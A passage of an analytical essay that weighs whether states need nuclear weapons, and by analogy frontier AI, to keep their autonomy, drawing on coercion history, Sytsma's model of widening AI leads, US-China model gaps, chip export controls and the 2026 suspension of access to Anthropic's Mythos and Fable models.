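| United States, Soviet Union | 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes |
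| Soviet Union, China | June 1969 | Return to border talks | No |
| Soviet Union, China | August 1969 | Return to border talks | Yes |
| United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | 1969 | End the Vietnam War | No |
| United States, Egypt | 1973 | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Egypt did, very likely for other reasons |
| India, Pakistan | 2001–02 | Stop supporting militants and hand over suspects | No |

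Three successes in ten is better than none. Downes and Glaser argue that in most of these cases the target could see the danger coming and could have backed out earlier. The governments that stayed in were determined, so the outcome was hard to predict and depended on what each side learned about the other during the crisis. This reasoning does not apply when the target is taken by surprise. Japan did not know in 1945 that it was fighting a country with atomic bombs, so it had not taken them into account.

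Only one of the three successes, the one against Japan, was against a state without nuclear weapons. Japan was already losing the war, the United States had actually used the bomb, and the Soviet Union joined the fighting against Japan the same week. The list includes no later case in which a nuclear threat clearly forced a non-nuclear state to give something up, which is a serious problem for the second step.

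A defender of the argument could reply that the successes are invisible because frightened governments give way before anyone threatens them. Finland's care not to provoke Moscow throughout the Cold War is weak evidence for this, because Finland signed its treaty with the Soviet Union in 1948, a year before the first Soviet nuclear test and after losing two wars to the Red Army. Downes and Glaser think that concessions large enough to matter would be easy to spot, and they don't know of any.

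Automating nuclear launch might make future threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a survey experiment on British members of parliament and the public, in which Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated the launch. Answering a survey is very different from abandoning an ally, but the result fits the auction, because a machine that will fire regardless removes the doubt about whether a leader would carry out the threat.

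The Estonian scenario also points to the main way nuclear weapons endanger states without them. Although they are poor tools for demanding territory, they can protect an army while it seizes territory. Russia would take Estonia with tanks and use its nuclear missiles to deter other countries from intervening.

### States that were attacked without the bomb

France was the first country to act on something close to the full five-step argument. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the Soviet premier sent both governments letters hinting at rocket attacks, and the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain. Both countries withdrew, and many French politicians concluded that France could not rely on Washington. Charles de Gaulle returned to power in 1958, and France tested its own bomb in 1960. In 1961 de Gaulle asked President Kennedy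 whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated military command.

De Gaulle's doubt about the American promise was reasonable, but Suez was an odd reason to build a bomb. Britain, a nuclear power since 1952, also gave way, mainly because the pound was in trouble.

Ukraine is the case people now cite most often. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian soil. In December 1994 Ukraine agreed to give them up, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect its borders. The promise did not commit anyone to fight for Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

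Russia would very likely not have driven on Kyiv if Ukraine had been able to destroy Moscow, but Ukraine never had that ability. Russia kept the launch codes, and Ukraine would have had to build its own command system and replace parts that only Russia made, with a collapsing economy and against the wishes of both Russia and the United States. Russia might also have attacked during this work. In 1994, Ukraine had to choose between giving up the warheads for some money and a weak promise, and starting an expensive and dangerous project that might have failed.

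The war in Ukraine since 2022 supports both sides of the argument. Russia's nuclear weapons were one reason NATO countries sent arms but not troops, which left Ukraine to do its own fighting. But those weapons did not make Ukraine surrender, and its government kept setting its own policies even though the country lost much land and many people.

Libya gave up a bomb programme in December 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who was killed that October. North Korea's foreign ministry said that year that the 2003 deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before an invasion. However, Libya was still years away from having a weapon when it gave up its centrifuge parts. A bomb would not have stopped the uprising, but it might well have deterred NATO from intervening.

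Iran had enriched uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but had no bomb when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a larger war against it on 28 February 2026. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has not been attacked. Other governments will have noticed the difference, which is the best recent evidence that a state hostile to the United States is safer with nuclear weapons than without them.

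The same comparison suggests that following North Korea is dangerous. In a study of nuclear programmes and armed conflict across many countries, Robison and colleagues found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to the bomb. Rivals have a reason to strike before it succeeds. The risk falls sharply once the state has the weapon, though not below that of states that never sought one. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, similarly found that opponents of nuclear states hold back from serious violence, but that states with unfinished programmes are more prone to crises.

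Israel also bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. So Iran can be read as having been attacked because it lacked a bomb, but also in large part because it seemed to be getting one. For a country with no powerful enemies, starting a programme might be the most dangerous thing it could do.

### States that stopped

Most states that could build nuclear weapons have not done so, which suggests that states can tolerate lacking them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 31 countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. South Africa later dismantled its six bombs, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states. The other 22 of the 31 have no nuclear weapons of their own today, and some 160 other states are not known to have seriously explored building them.

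Not all of the 22 stopped freely. War and inspections ended Iraq's programme, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up theirs. Although these cases don't show that states can comfortably do without the bomb, they do show that strong states often put a lot of effort into keeping weaker ones from competing, which is the opposite of the pressure the argument describes.

Four countries that had the means and chose otherwise are more informative.

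- **Sweden** began research in 1945 and considered building about a hundred small weapons to use against a Soviet landing. It belonged to no alliance. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in 1968.
- **West Germany** promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, at a time when the Soviet army was stationed on its border. The united Germany repeated the promise in 1990.
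- **Japan** commissioned secret studies in the late 1960s, which concluded that a bomb was possible but would cost too much politically. It still owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of weapons.
- **Brazil** had a secret military programme, and so did its rival Argentina. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists both among the states that stayed outside the treaty with active weapons programmes. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites.

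None of these countries lost control of its own policies. Germany and Japan became two of the richest countries in the world. Sweden had confrontations with the Soviet Union, including one in 1981 when a Soviet submarine ran aground near a Swedish naval base. But it kept an independent foreign policy that often irritated other governments, and it loudly criticised the American war in Vietnam.

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, sets out three models of why states build or give up the bomb. In the security model, states build it because of foreign threats, especially nuclear ones, so each new nuclear state gives its rivals a reason to follow. The fourth step of the argument uses the same reasoning. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves people inside the country, such as nuclear scientists who want funding, officers who want a larger role or politicians who want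 votes. In the norms model, states build or refuse the bomb because of what it symbolises. In the 1950s it was a mark of a great power, but after the Non-Proliferation Treaty it increasingly became a mark of a pariah.

The security model explains part of the record well. The Soviet Union followed the United States in building nuclear weapons, China feared both, India followed China, and Pakistan followed India. The model can also explain why some states stopped. South Africa gave up its weapons after Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola and the Soviet threat faded.

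Security explains other cases less well. Arms Control Wonk (2011) summarises Sagan's point that security alone does not explain why states in dangerous neighbourhoods, such as Ukraine and Egypt, gave up the bomb or never sought it. Egypt had fought several wars against Israel, which had nuclear weapons by the end of the 1960s, yet it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1981. Sweden also went without the bomb although it still faced a threat. Its ruling Social Democrats were divided, the party's women's organisation campaigned against the bomb, and the armed forces realised that it would use up the money for their aircraft. In Brazil and Argentina, civilian governments replaced the generals and wanted trade and foreign credit more than a weapon. Sagan sees national prestige as well as fear behind even France's bomb, and West Germany, which was closer to the Soviet tanks, did without one.

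Farago (2025) disputes this in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, arguing that domestic politics and norms matter but that security considerations lie behind them. Campaigning against the bomb is easier in a country that feels safe. Farago therefore warns the United States not to count on democracy or good intentions to keep allies that face growing nuclear threats from seeking nuclear weapons.

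Sweden is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with Farago's argument. Swedish officers had secret contacts with NATO countries and probably expected Western help if the Soviet Union attacked. When Sweden felt much less safe after 2022, it gave up two centuries of neutrality and joined NATO. It responded to the threat, as the security model would predict, but it did so by finding allies and did not restart its nuclear weapons programme.

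The claim that no government would accept the disadvantages of forgoing nuclear weapons is false as a general rule. Governments that could have built the bomb chose not to, knowing what they were giving up. The claim is much more plausible for the few states that have a powerful enemy and no protector. North Korea, Pakistan and Israel all decided that they needed the bomb, and it is hard to say that they were wrong about their own safety.

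### Borrowing another state's deterrent

The American nuclear umbrella covers about thirty countries, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the other members of NATO. In theory, it protects them as well as their own nuclear weapons would, without the expense or the risk of being attacked while building them.

De Gaulle pointed out the weakness of the American nuclear umbrella, which is that the United States has to risk nuclear war over something its ally values more than it does. North Korea can now probably reach American cities with its missiles, so an American president who defended Seoul with nuclear weapons might lose Los Angeles. The United States has tried to deal with this by stationing troops in the countries it protects. An attack on South Korea would kill Americans on the first day, which gives the United States more at stake. Nobody can know whether that is enough, but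 no enemy has invaded a country under the umbrella.

One drawback of this protection is that it makes allies dependent on their protector. In the 1960s the United States was losing gold because foreign central banks were exchanging their dollars for it. American officials made clear to West Germany that the troops stationed there might leave if it exchanged its dollars too. In 1967 the head of the German central bank promised in writing not to do so. In the mid-1970s Washington threatened its alliance with South Korea until Seoul cancelled the purchase of a French plant that could have produced plutonium. New Zealand lost American protection altogether after it banned nuclear-armed ships.

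A state can lose its strategic autonomy to an enemy that threatens it or to a protector whose permission it needs. A nuclear umbrella reduces the danger from the enemy but makes the state more dependent on its protector. For West Germany this was a good bargain by almost any standard, since it gave up some freedom over its foreign reserves in exchange for safety from the Soviet army. The bargain gets worse when the protector becomes less reliable or demands more.

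Many European governments have feared that since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February Friedrich Merz, soon to be Germany's chancellor, said he wanted to talk to France and Britain about whether their nuclear weapons could protect Germany too. In March the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. France and Britain agreed in July to coordinate their nuclear forces more closely. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and involve European partners in its nuclear exercises, but that the French president alone would still decide whether to fire.

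De Gaulle built the French bomb because he didn't believe that an American president would risk New York to defend Paris, and Poland now has to ask the same question about French protection. France is closer to the danger than the United States is and cannot leave Europe, but it has about 290 warheads, while the United States has thousands. Britain draws its missiles from a stock it shares with the American navy, so relying on Britain would still leave Poland partly dependent on the United States.

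South Koreans are debating whether to build their own nuclear weapons, and about three quarters said in a 2025 poll that they wanted them. In January 2023, then-President Yoon Suk Yeol publicly raised the possibility. Three months later, the United States gave Seoul a regular say in nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build its own weapons. Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, has kept to that policy. In late 2025, Lee obtained American support for nuclear-powered submarines and for a process that could lead to South Korea enriching uranium for civilian use.

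The Pentagon's defence strategy of January 2026 shifted more of the burden of deterring North Korea to South Korea, which it described as able to take primary responsibility with more limited American support. This strengthens the case for a South Korean bomb, but the objections are still considerable. South Korea depends on exports and imports the fuel for its reactors, so sanctions would hurt it far more than they hurt North Korea. It would also have to get through the period when it was close to having a weapon but did not yet have one, possibly without American troops. Enriching its own uranium would shorten that period and let Seoul put off the decision on whether to build a bomb.

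## Whether a lead in AI closes or widens

South Korea can put off deciding whether to build a nuclear weapon partly because one built ten years from now would deter North Korea about as well as one built today. Whether a government can put off AI in the same way depends on whether the leader's advantage shrinks or grows. If others copy each advance within months, a state that waits loses little and avoids the cost of going first. But if the advantage grows, that state may never catch up, and it becomes much harder to reject the claim that each state must acquire the technology.

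Most past technologies spread. Until the 1820s Britain forbade its skilled textile workers to emigrate, and it banned the export of many machines until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left anyway in 1789 and helped build a spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory. AI may well spread too. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, argues that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, it tends to get cheaper to reproduce as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.

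AI could also break the pattern, because it can do research. An AI system that writes code and runs experiments can help build its successor. The laboratory with the best system would then improve fastest, and its lead would grow. Researchers call a runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whoever was ahead at that point might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to give it lasting control over all its rivals.

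In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tried to work out when a lead in AI would close and when it would widen. The title is RAND's term for an economic lead that reinforces itself, so that followers fall further behind. An intelligence explosion is one way to get such a lead, but Sytsma's model includes others.

### How one gap feeds another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Both have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sytsma defines as AI that can do any job a person can. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts between three months and two years and then fades. After that, whether the lead closes or widens depends on four gaps between the two economies.

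- **Technology** is how good each side's AI is. This gap narrows as the follower learns from the leader, and widens as the leader gains experience from putting its AI to work.
- **Deployment** is how much of the economy's work AI does. Better AI gets more use, which widens the gap. It narrows as the leader runs out of new uses and the follower imitates the old ones.
- **Hardware** means chips, data centres and electricity. The richer side can afford more of it. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the surplus stays idle and teaches it nothing.
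- **Capital** is everything else that makes workers productive, such as machines and buildings. It follows income, either almost at once or over many years.

The income gap between the leader and the follower depends on capital, technology and deployment. Sytsma gives capital a weight of 0.3 and the combination of technology and deployment 0.7, close to the usual split between capital and labour in rich economies. If the leader's AI is suddenly twice as good as the follower's and everything else is equal, the leader's income rises to about 1.6 times the follower's. The extra income pays for more machines and buildings, which eventually make the leader twice as rich as the follower.

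The leader can also spend its extra income on chips. More chips let it deploy more AI, it learns from that deployment how to make better AI, and better AI raises its income again. Whether this feedback loop keeps growing or fades depends on how strong each step is compared with the forces that help rivals catch up.

### The condition for a lead that feeds itself

When hardware is plentiful, only technology and deployment matter for this question. Sytsma measures both gaps on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the two sides are level. Each year the technology gap changes by λx times its own size plus β times the deployment gap. The deployment gap changes by λz times its own size plus ρ times the technology gap. If both λs are negative, so that each gap would close if left alone, the lead still feeds itself whenever

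βρ > λxλz

The table explains the symbols and gives their values in two of Sytsma's illustrative cases, the "development flywheel" and the "scaling wall".

| Symbol | Meaning | Development flywheel | Scaling wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | How much the deployment gap adds to the technology gap each year | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| ρ | How much the technology gap adds to the deployment gap each year | 0.9 | 0.1 |
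| λx | How fast the technology gap closes by itself | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| βρ | Strength of the loop | 0.81 | 0.005 |
| λxλz | Strength of the forces closing the gaps | 0.04 | 0.0625 |

The flywheel and the scaling wall show why the products matter. In the flywheel, a deployment gap of 1 adds 0.9 a year to the technology gap, which loses a fifth of its size each year, so the technology gap heads towards 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. By the same arithmetic, a technology gap of 4.5 can sustain a deployment gap of about 20, far more than the original 1, so the lead keeps growing. At the scaling wall, where further progress is hard and others copy quickly, a deployment gap of 1 leads to a technology gap of only 0.2. That can sustain a deployment gap of 0.08, so the lead shrinks towards zero.

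The flywheel does not require AI that improves itself. The follower in this case imitates quickly, since a λ of −0.2 would halve a gap in about three and a half years. It still falls behind because the leader learns even faster from using its AI.

When chips are scarce, the leader can deploy only as much AI as its hardware allows, so its lead grows only if its extra income buys hardware fast enough. In a third case, which Sytsma calls the "stable gap", only the shortage of hardware stops the lead from growing continually. If chips were plentiful, the feedback loop would sustain that growth (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, against 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). A follower might therefore be safer when chips are scarce for everyone, as long as the leader's profits don't let it outbid everyone else for them.

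In the model, an intelligence explosion means that λx is positive, so a technology gap makes itself larger. This alone is enough for the lead to grow, however little the rest of the economy uses AI.

### What four thousand simulations can tell

Because nobody knows the true values of these numbers, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and examined the two economies after twenty years.

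In about a fifth of the runs, the system was one in which early leads fade. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted, the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower. If the two start level, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for two decades to get that far ahead. In the remaining runs the gap was widening, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after twenty years.

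Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) had a positive λx. Another 80 reached it because the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and only two did so through the flywheel alone.

These figures depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as odds, for example that there is about an even chance of one country becoming a hundred times as rich as its rival. The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely, so about five runs in eight have an intelligence explosion built in before the simulation starts. All of these runs diverge, because a positive λx guarantees divergence. A range from −0.30 to zero would have produced no explosions.

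The results are very different in the roughly 1,500 runs without an explosion term. A little over half of them converged, and only 82, about one in eighteen, reached a hundredfold gap. Even these figures probably overstate the danger, because Sytsma had no data on β and ρ and drew both from the whole range between zero and one. At the middle of the ranges, βρ is 0.25 while λxλz is only about 0.03, so a typical run starts well past the threshold when chips are plentiful.

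The upper limit of 0.50 for λx also rests on thin evidence. Sytsma started from an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that automating AI research would make software progress three to six times as fast, and used a figure of four. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. The second assumption amounts to an answer to whether leads last, and the model cannot run without it. The calculation also treats a faster rate of progress as if it were a lead that grows faster as it gets larger, which is what a positive λx means. If a leader always improves faster by the same amount, its lead grows at a steady rate.

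Sytsma is mostly careful, describing the results as the direction and strength of competitive pressures, not as forecasts. A shorter essay about the work, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, makes the bolder claim that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions." That seems too strong, because 96 per cent of the extreme outcomes include a process that nobody has yet observed at that scale. The model does establish that imitation alone doesn't guarantee that a lead will close.

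### Acting once the gap is obvious

Governments tend to respond to a rival's lead only when they can see it. Sytsma therefore assumed that the follower would not respond until the leader was five times as rich, and tested two policies on the runs that would otherwise have ended in a hundredfold gap.

The first policy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains to slow its research and expansion. Without an explosion term, this prevented a hundredfold gap in 30 per cent of cases when the follower applied it weakly and in 93 per cent when the follower applied it strongly. With the term, the figures were 3 and 12 per cent, and when strong denial failed, it delayed the gap by little more than a year on average. The second policy, ecosystem containment, is meant to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI. It prevented the gap in 10 to 19 per cent of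 cases without the explosion term and in fewer than 1 per cent with it.

Acting earlier helps only a little in the runs with an explosion. Strong denial at the earliest moment Sytsma tested prevented the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time. The effect is small partly because Sytsma defined even strong denial as lowering λx by only 0.06, which usually leaves it positive. The success rates without an explosion come from only 82 runs, and they depend on the assumption that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can still cut the leader off from things it needs. A follower with a monopoly on an essential mineral or machine might manage that, but most states have no such monopoly.

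These results support the five-step argument for some states and weaken it for others. If an intelligence explosion is coming, a government close to the frontier has a strong reason to act now, because acting later will hardly help. A government that is far behind has much less reason to join the race, because it would be making sacrifices with almost no chance of catching up. In this scenario, where competition is most dangerous, Brazil would gain very little by trying to build its own frontier laboratory and might do better to seek an agreement or an ally.

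### The gap between American and Chinese models

The only real contest at the frontier so far is between American and Chinese laboratories, and the American lead has not appeared to keep growing. Most estimates of the gap for 2026 are close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured up to 2025, although some headlines reported that the gap had vanished.

In April, Stanford University's AI Index said the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026), because the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March. The comparison uses Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In May 2023, the best American model had scored over 1,300 points there and the best Chinese one under 1,000 (Fortune, 2026).

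Two weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek's new V4 Pro about eight months behind. Its results help to explain the disagreement. On a test of advanced school mathematics, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A test on which nearly every model gets close to full marks makes the gap look tiny, whatever the models can do elsewhere. The gap also depended on which tests were chosen, since on the ones DeepSeek reported itself, its model matched American models that were about two months old.

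The same thing happened in July with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a test on 41 software flaws, the best models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

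Most of these measurements use different methods, so it is hard to say whether the gap is growing. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had fallen slightly further behind than the three months Epoch AI measured in 2025. The British institute found that the gap had narrowed over a longer period. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged a Chinese model from June to be about as capable as an American one from the previous December. In early December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier. Together, the figures suggest that the lag fluctuates without a clear trend.

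Comparing public models may understate the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Chinese laboratories release a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If so, the American companies very likely have much better models in-house. This matters a good deal for an intelligence explosion, since a company would use its best model for research even if it were unreleased.

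How China keeps up also matters. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Many people believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on it heavily, though several of them deny this. Distillation would let a laboratory follow the leader cheaply but would do little to help it overtake, and it works only while the leader lets others use its best models. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and Tom's Hardware warned that the lag could reach nine months, assuming such measures work. So λx may depend partly on the leader's own choices, because a leader can prolong its advantage by making itself harder to copy, though this usually means selling less.

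Open-weight releases can also help the follower by reducing the income a leader earns from better technology. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. For such tasks, a six-month-old model may be good enough, in which case a technology gap produces hardly any income gap. If customers do switch to cheaper models, the leading companies also lose some of the profits they would have spent on chips, which weakens the reinvestment loop. Chinese companies have the same problem. The Business Times reported a Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that the Chinese AI industry might make no profit until 2030 because of a price war involving more than 1,100 language models.

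The hardware gap is wider. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chip performs 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin performs 35 to 50 quadrillion, depending on the task. China can partly compensate by using more chips, but a lasting American lead still seems most plausible in hardware, especially as American export controls aim to preserve it.

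None of this rules out an intelligence explosion, which may not have started yet. If one did start, the gap in ability could grow quickly even if the lag in months stayed the same. Eth and Davidson estimate that recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months. At that pace, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having a little over twice the computing power. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the same lead would be equivalent to having about 25 times the computing power. The follower would speed up seven months later, and the gap would shrink once the leader ran into limits, so the danger would lie in what the leader could do before then.

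### Why factories and offices slow a lead down

Sceptics doubt that a lead in software can turn into a lead in anything else so quickly. Sytsma's own figures partly support them. A chip factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, and a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. Even smartphones, which people bought willingly and learned to use quickly, took four years to spread from 10 to 50 per cent of the population.

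Armed forces are slower still. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Better AI would have shortened the design work, but much of those fourteen years went on flight tests, budget disputes and changes to the requirements. As Horowitz argued about aircraft carriers, an organisation also has to change how it works before it gets much out of a new technology.

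The model leaves out most of these obstacles. It assumes that each side uses its resources efficiently, although Sytsma concedes that regulation and organisational inertia could keep the use of AI far below what is possible. It also assumes that AI can replace people in every task. As long as some tasks still need people, adding more AI to the rest brings smaller and smaller gains. For example, a company that can design a drug in a day still has to wait years for the clinical trial. The model also assumes that the follower doesn't try harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma notes that if it did, a gap that would otherwise grow without limit could level off, though at a very large size.

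The best reply to the sceptics is that slowing the growth of a lead doesn't close it. In Sytsma's runs with a six-month head start, making capital adjust slowly cut the share with a hundredfold gap from 53 to 45 per cent, but raised the share in which leads fade only from 20 to 22 per cent. Many obstacles also hold back the follower at least as much as the leader, and AI might eventually speed up factory construction. Even so, delay helps a follower a lot. In Sytsma's runs the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 without one. A government that has ten years can copy, buy, form alliances or negotiate, and the model includes no allies or third countries.

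### Wealth and coercion

Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey. Whether even a hundredfold lead in income would bring military or political dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and the choices governments make, and the model covers none of these.

South Korea's income per person is already about thirty times North Korea's, yet for decades South Korean governments have been unable to make the North disarm. The South's wealth does pay for a far better-equipped army, which could be enough against a poor neighbour that had no bomb and no allies.

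## What states without leading AI lose

A government that leads in AI can put pressure on other countries without fighting them, by blocking sales of the chips that AI runs on or ordering its companies to cut off foreign customers. AI may also help it find targets faster in war and read other governments' messages in peacetime. Events in 2026 give some idea of how much each of these harms the countries affected.

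### Chips and rented computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. In May 2026 the American export-control bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even when delivering them outside China (BIS, 2026). Chinese developers could still rent time on Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres, because renting did not require them to take delivery of the chips.

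A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also restricts renting computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to tell cloud companies that renting out computing power needed no licence, and had backed a bill to grant the authority it now claims, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

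Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is especially exposed because it rents its computing power for training and prefers overseas providers. According to an unnamed person in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Its next flagship model might then arrive around mid-2027.

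That may not happen. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that the bureau will decide case by case. Other Chinese developers also have more alternatives. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips, and that 2027 will be critical in showing whether these systems can handle long training runs.

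Even under the pessimistic forecast, China would be delayed but would still have several strong AI laboratories and its nuclear weapons. The rule is also not compellence in Schelling's sense, because it sets no conditions China could meet to get the chips back. It makes China weaker than it would otherwise be, but gives the United States no say in China's decisions.

The same rule affects Brazil's choices more. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the US government considers buyers there unusually likely to pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt, so they can equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian company can. According to the five-step argument, Brazil should acquire AI so that it no longer needs another state's permission, but it would need American permission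 to start acquiring it.

The clearest case of actual coercion is American pressure on an ally, the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML makes almost all the machines that print circuits onto advanced chips, and these machines contain American parts. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, recounts that Washington pressed the Netherlands to refuse export licences for China by threatening to cut off the parts. The Dutch government gave up some control of its trade policy even though every leading chipmaker needs ASML's machines. Späth attributes this to the country's dependence on the United States for both defence and components. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which electronics need, and it can threaten to withhold them because it does not rely on the United States for its defence.

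On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not their use through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). These terms are fairly mild, but a country that switched from American to Chinese suppliers would still depend on a government that can change them.

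### Access to the strongest models

A government can cut off access to a finished model much faster than it can deprive a laboratory of chips. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security holes in software, to about fifty organisations, including 12 large American technology companies. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested it. At that stage a private company, rather than a government, was deciding who got access. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the news site Politico contacted eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model.

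On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker, publicly available models could find the same software flaws.

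The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). Washington approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still discussing its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 with the US government (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). In September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026).

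According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners.

How much Europe lost is debatable. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) argued that the immediate economic harm would be small, because the models were only days old and probably no European company had built its business around them. Anthropic's older models also kept working. Washington was not trying to change any European policy, and American customers lost the models too. The loss was more serious for ENISA, which helps protect European networks. It went without one of the best tools for finding security holes while some American companies still had a version of it.

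The European Commission's action plan of 7 July conceded that companies outside the EU develop most frontier AI and that its availability often depends on opaque decisions (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

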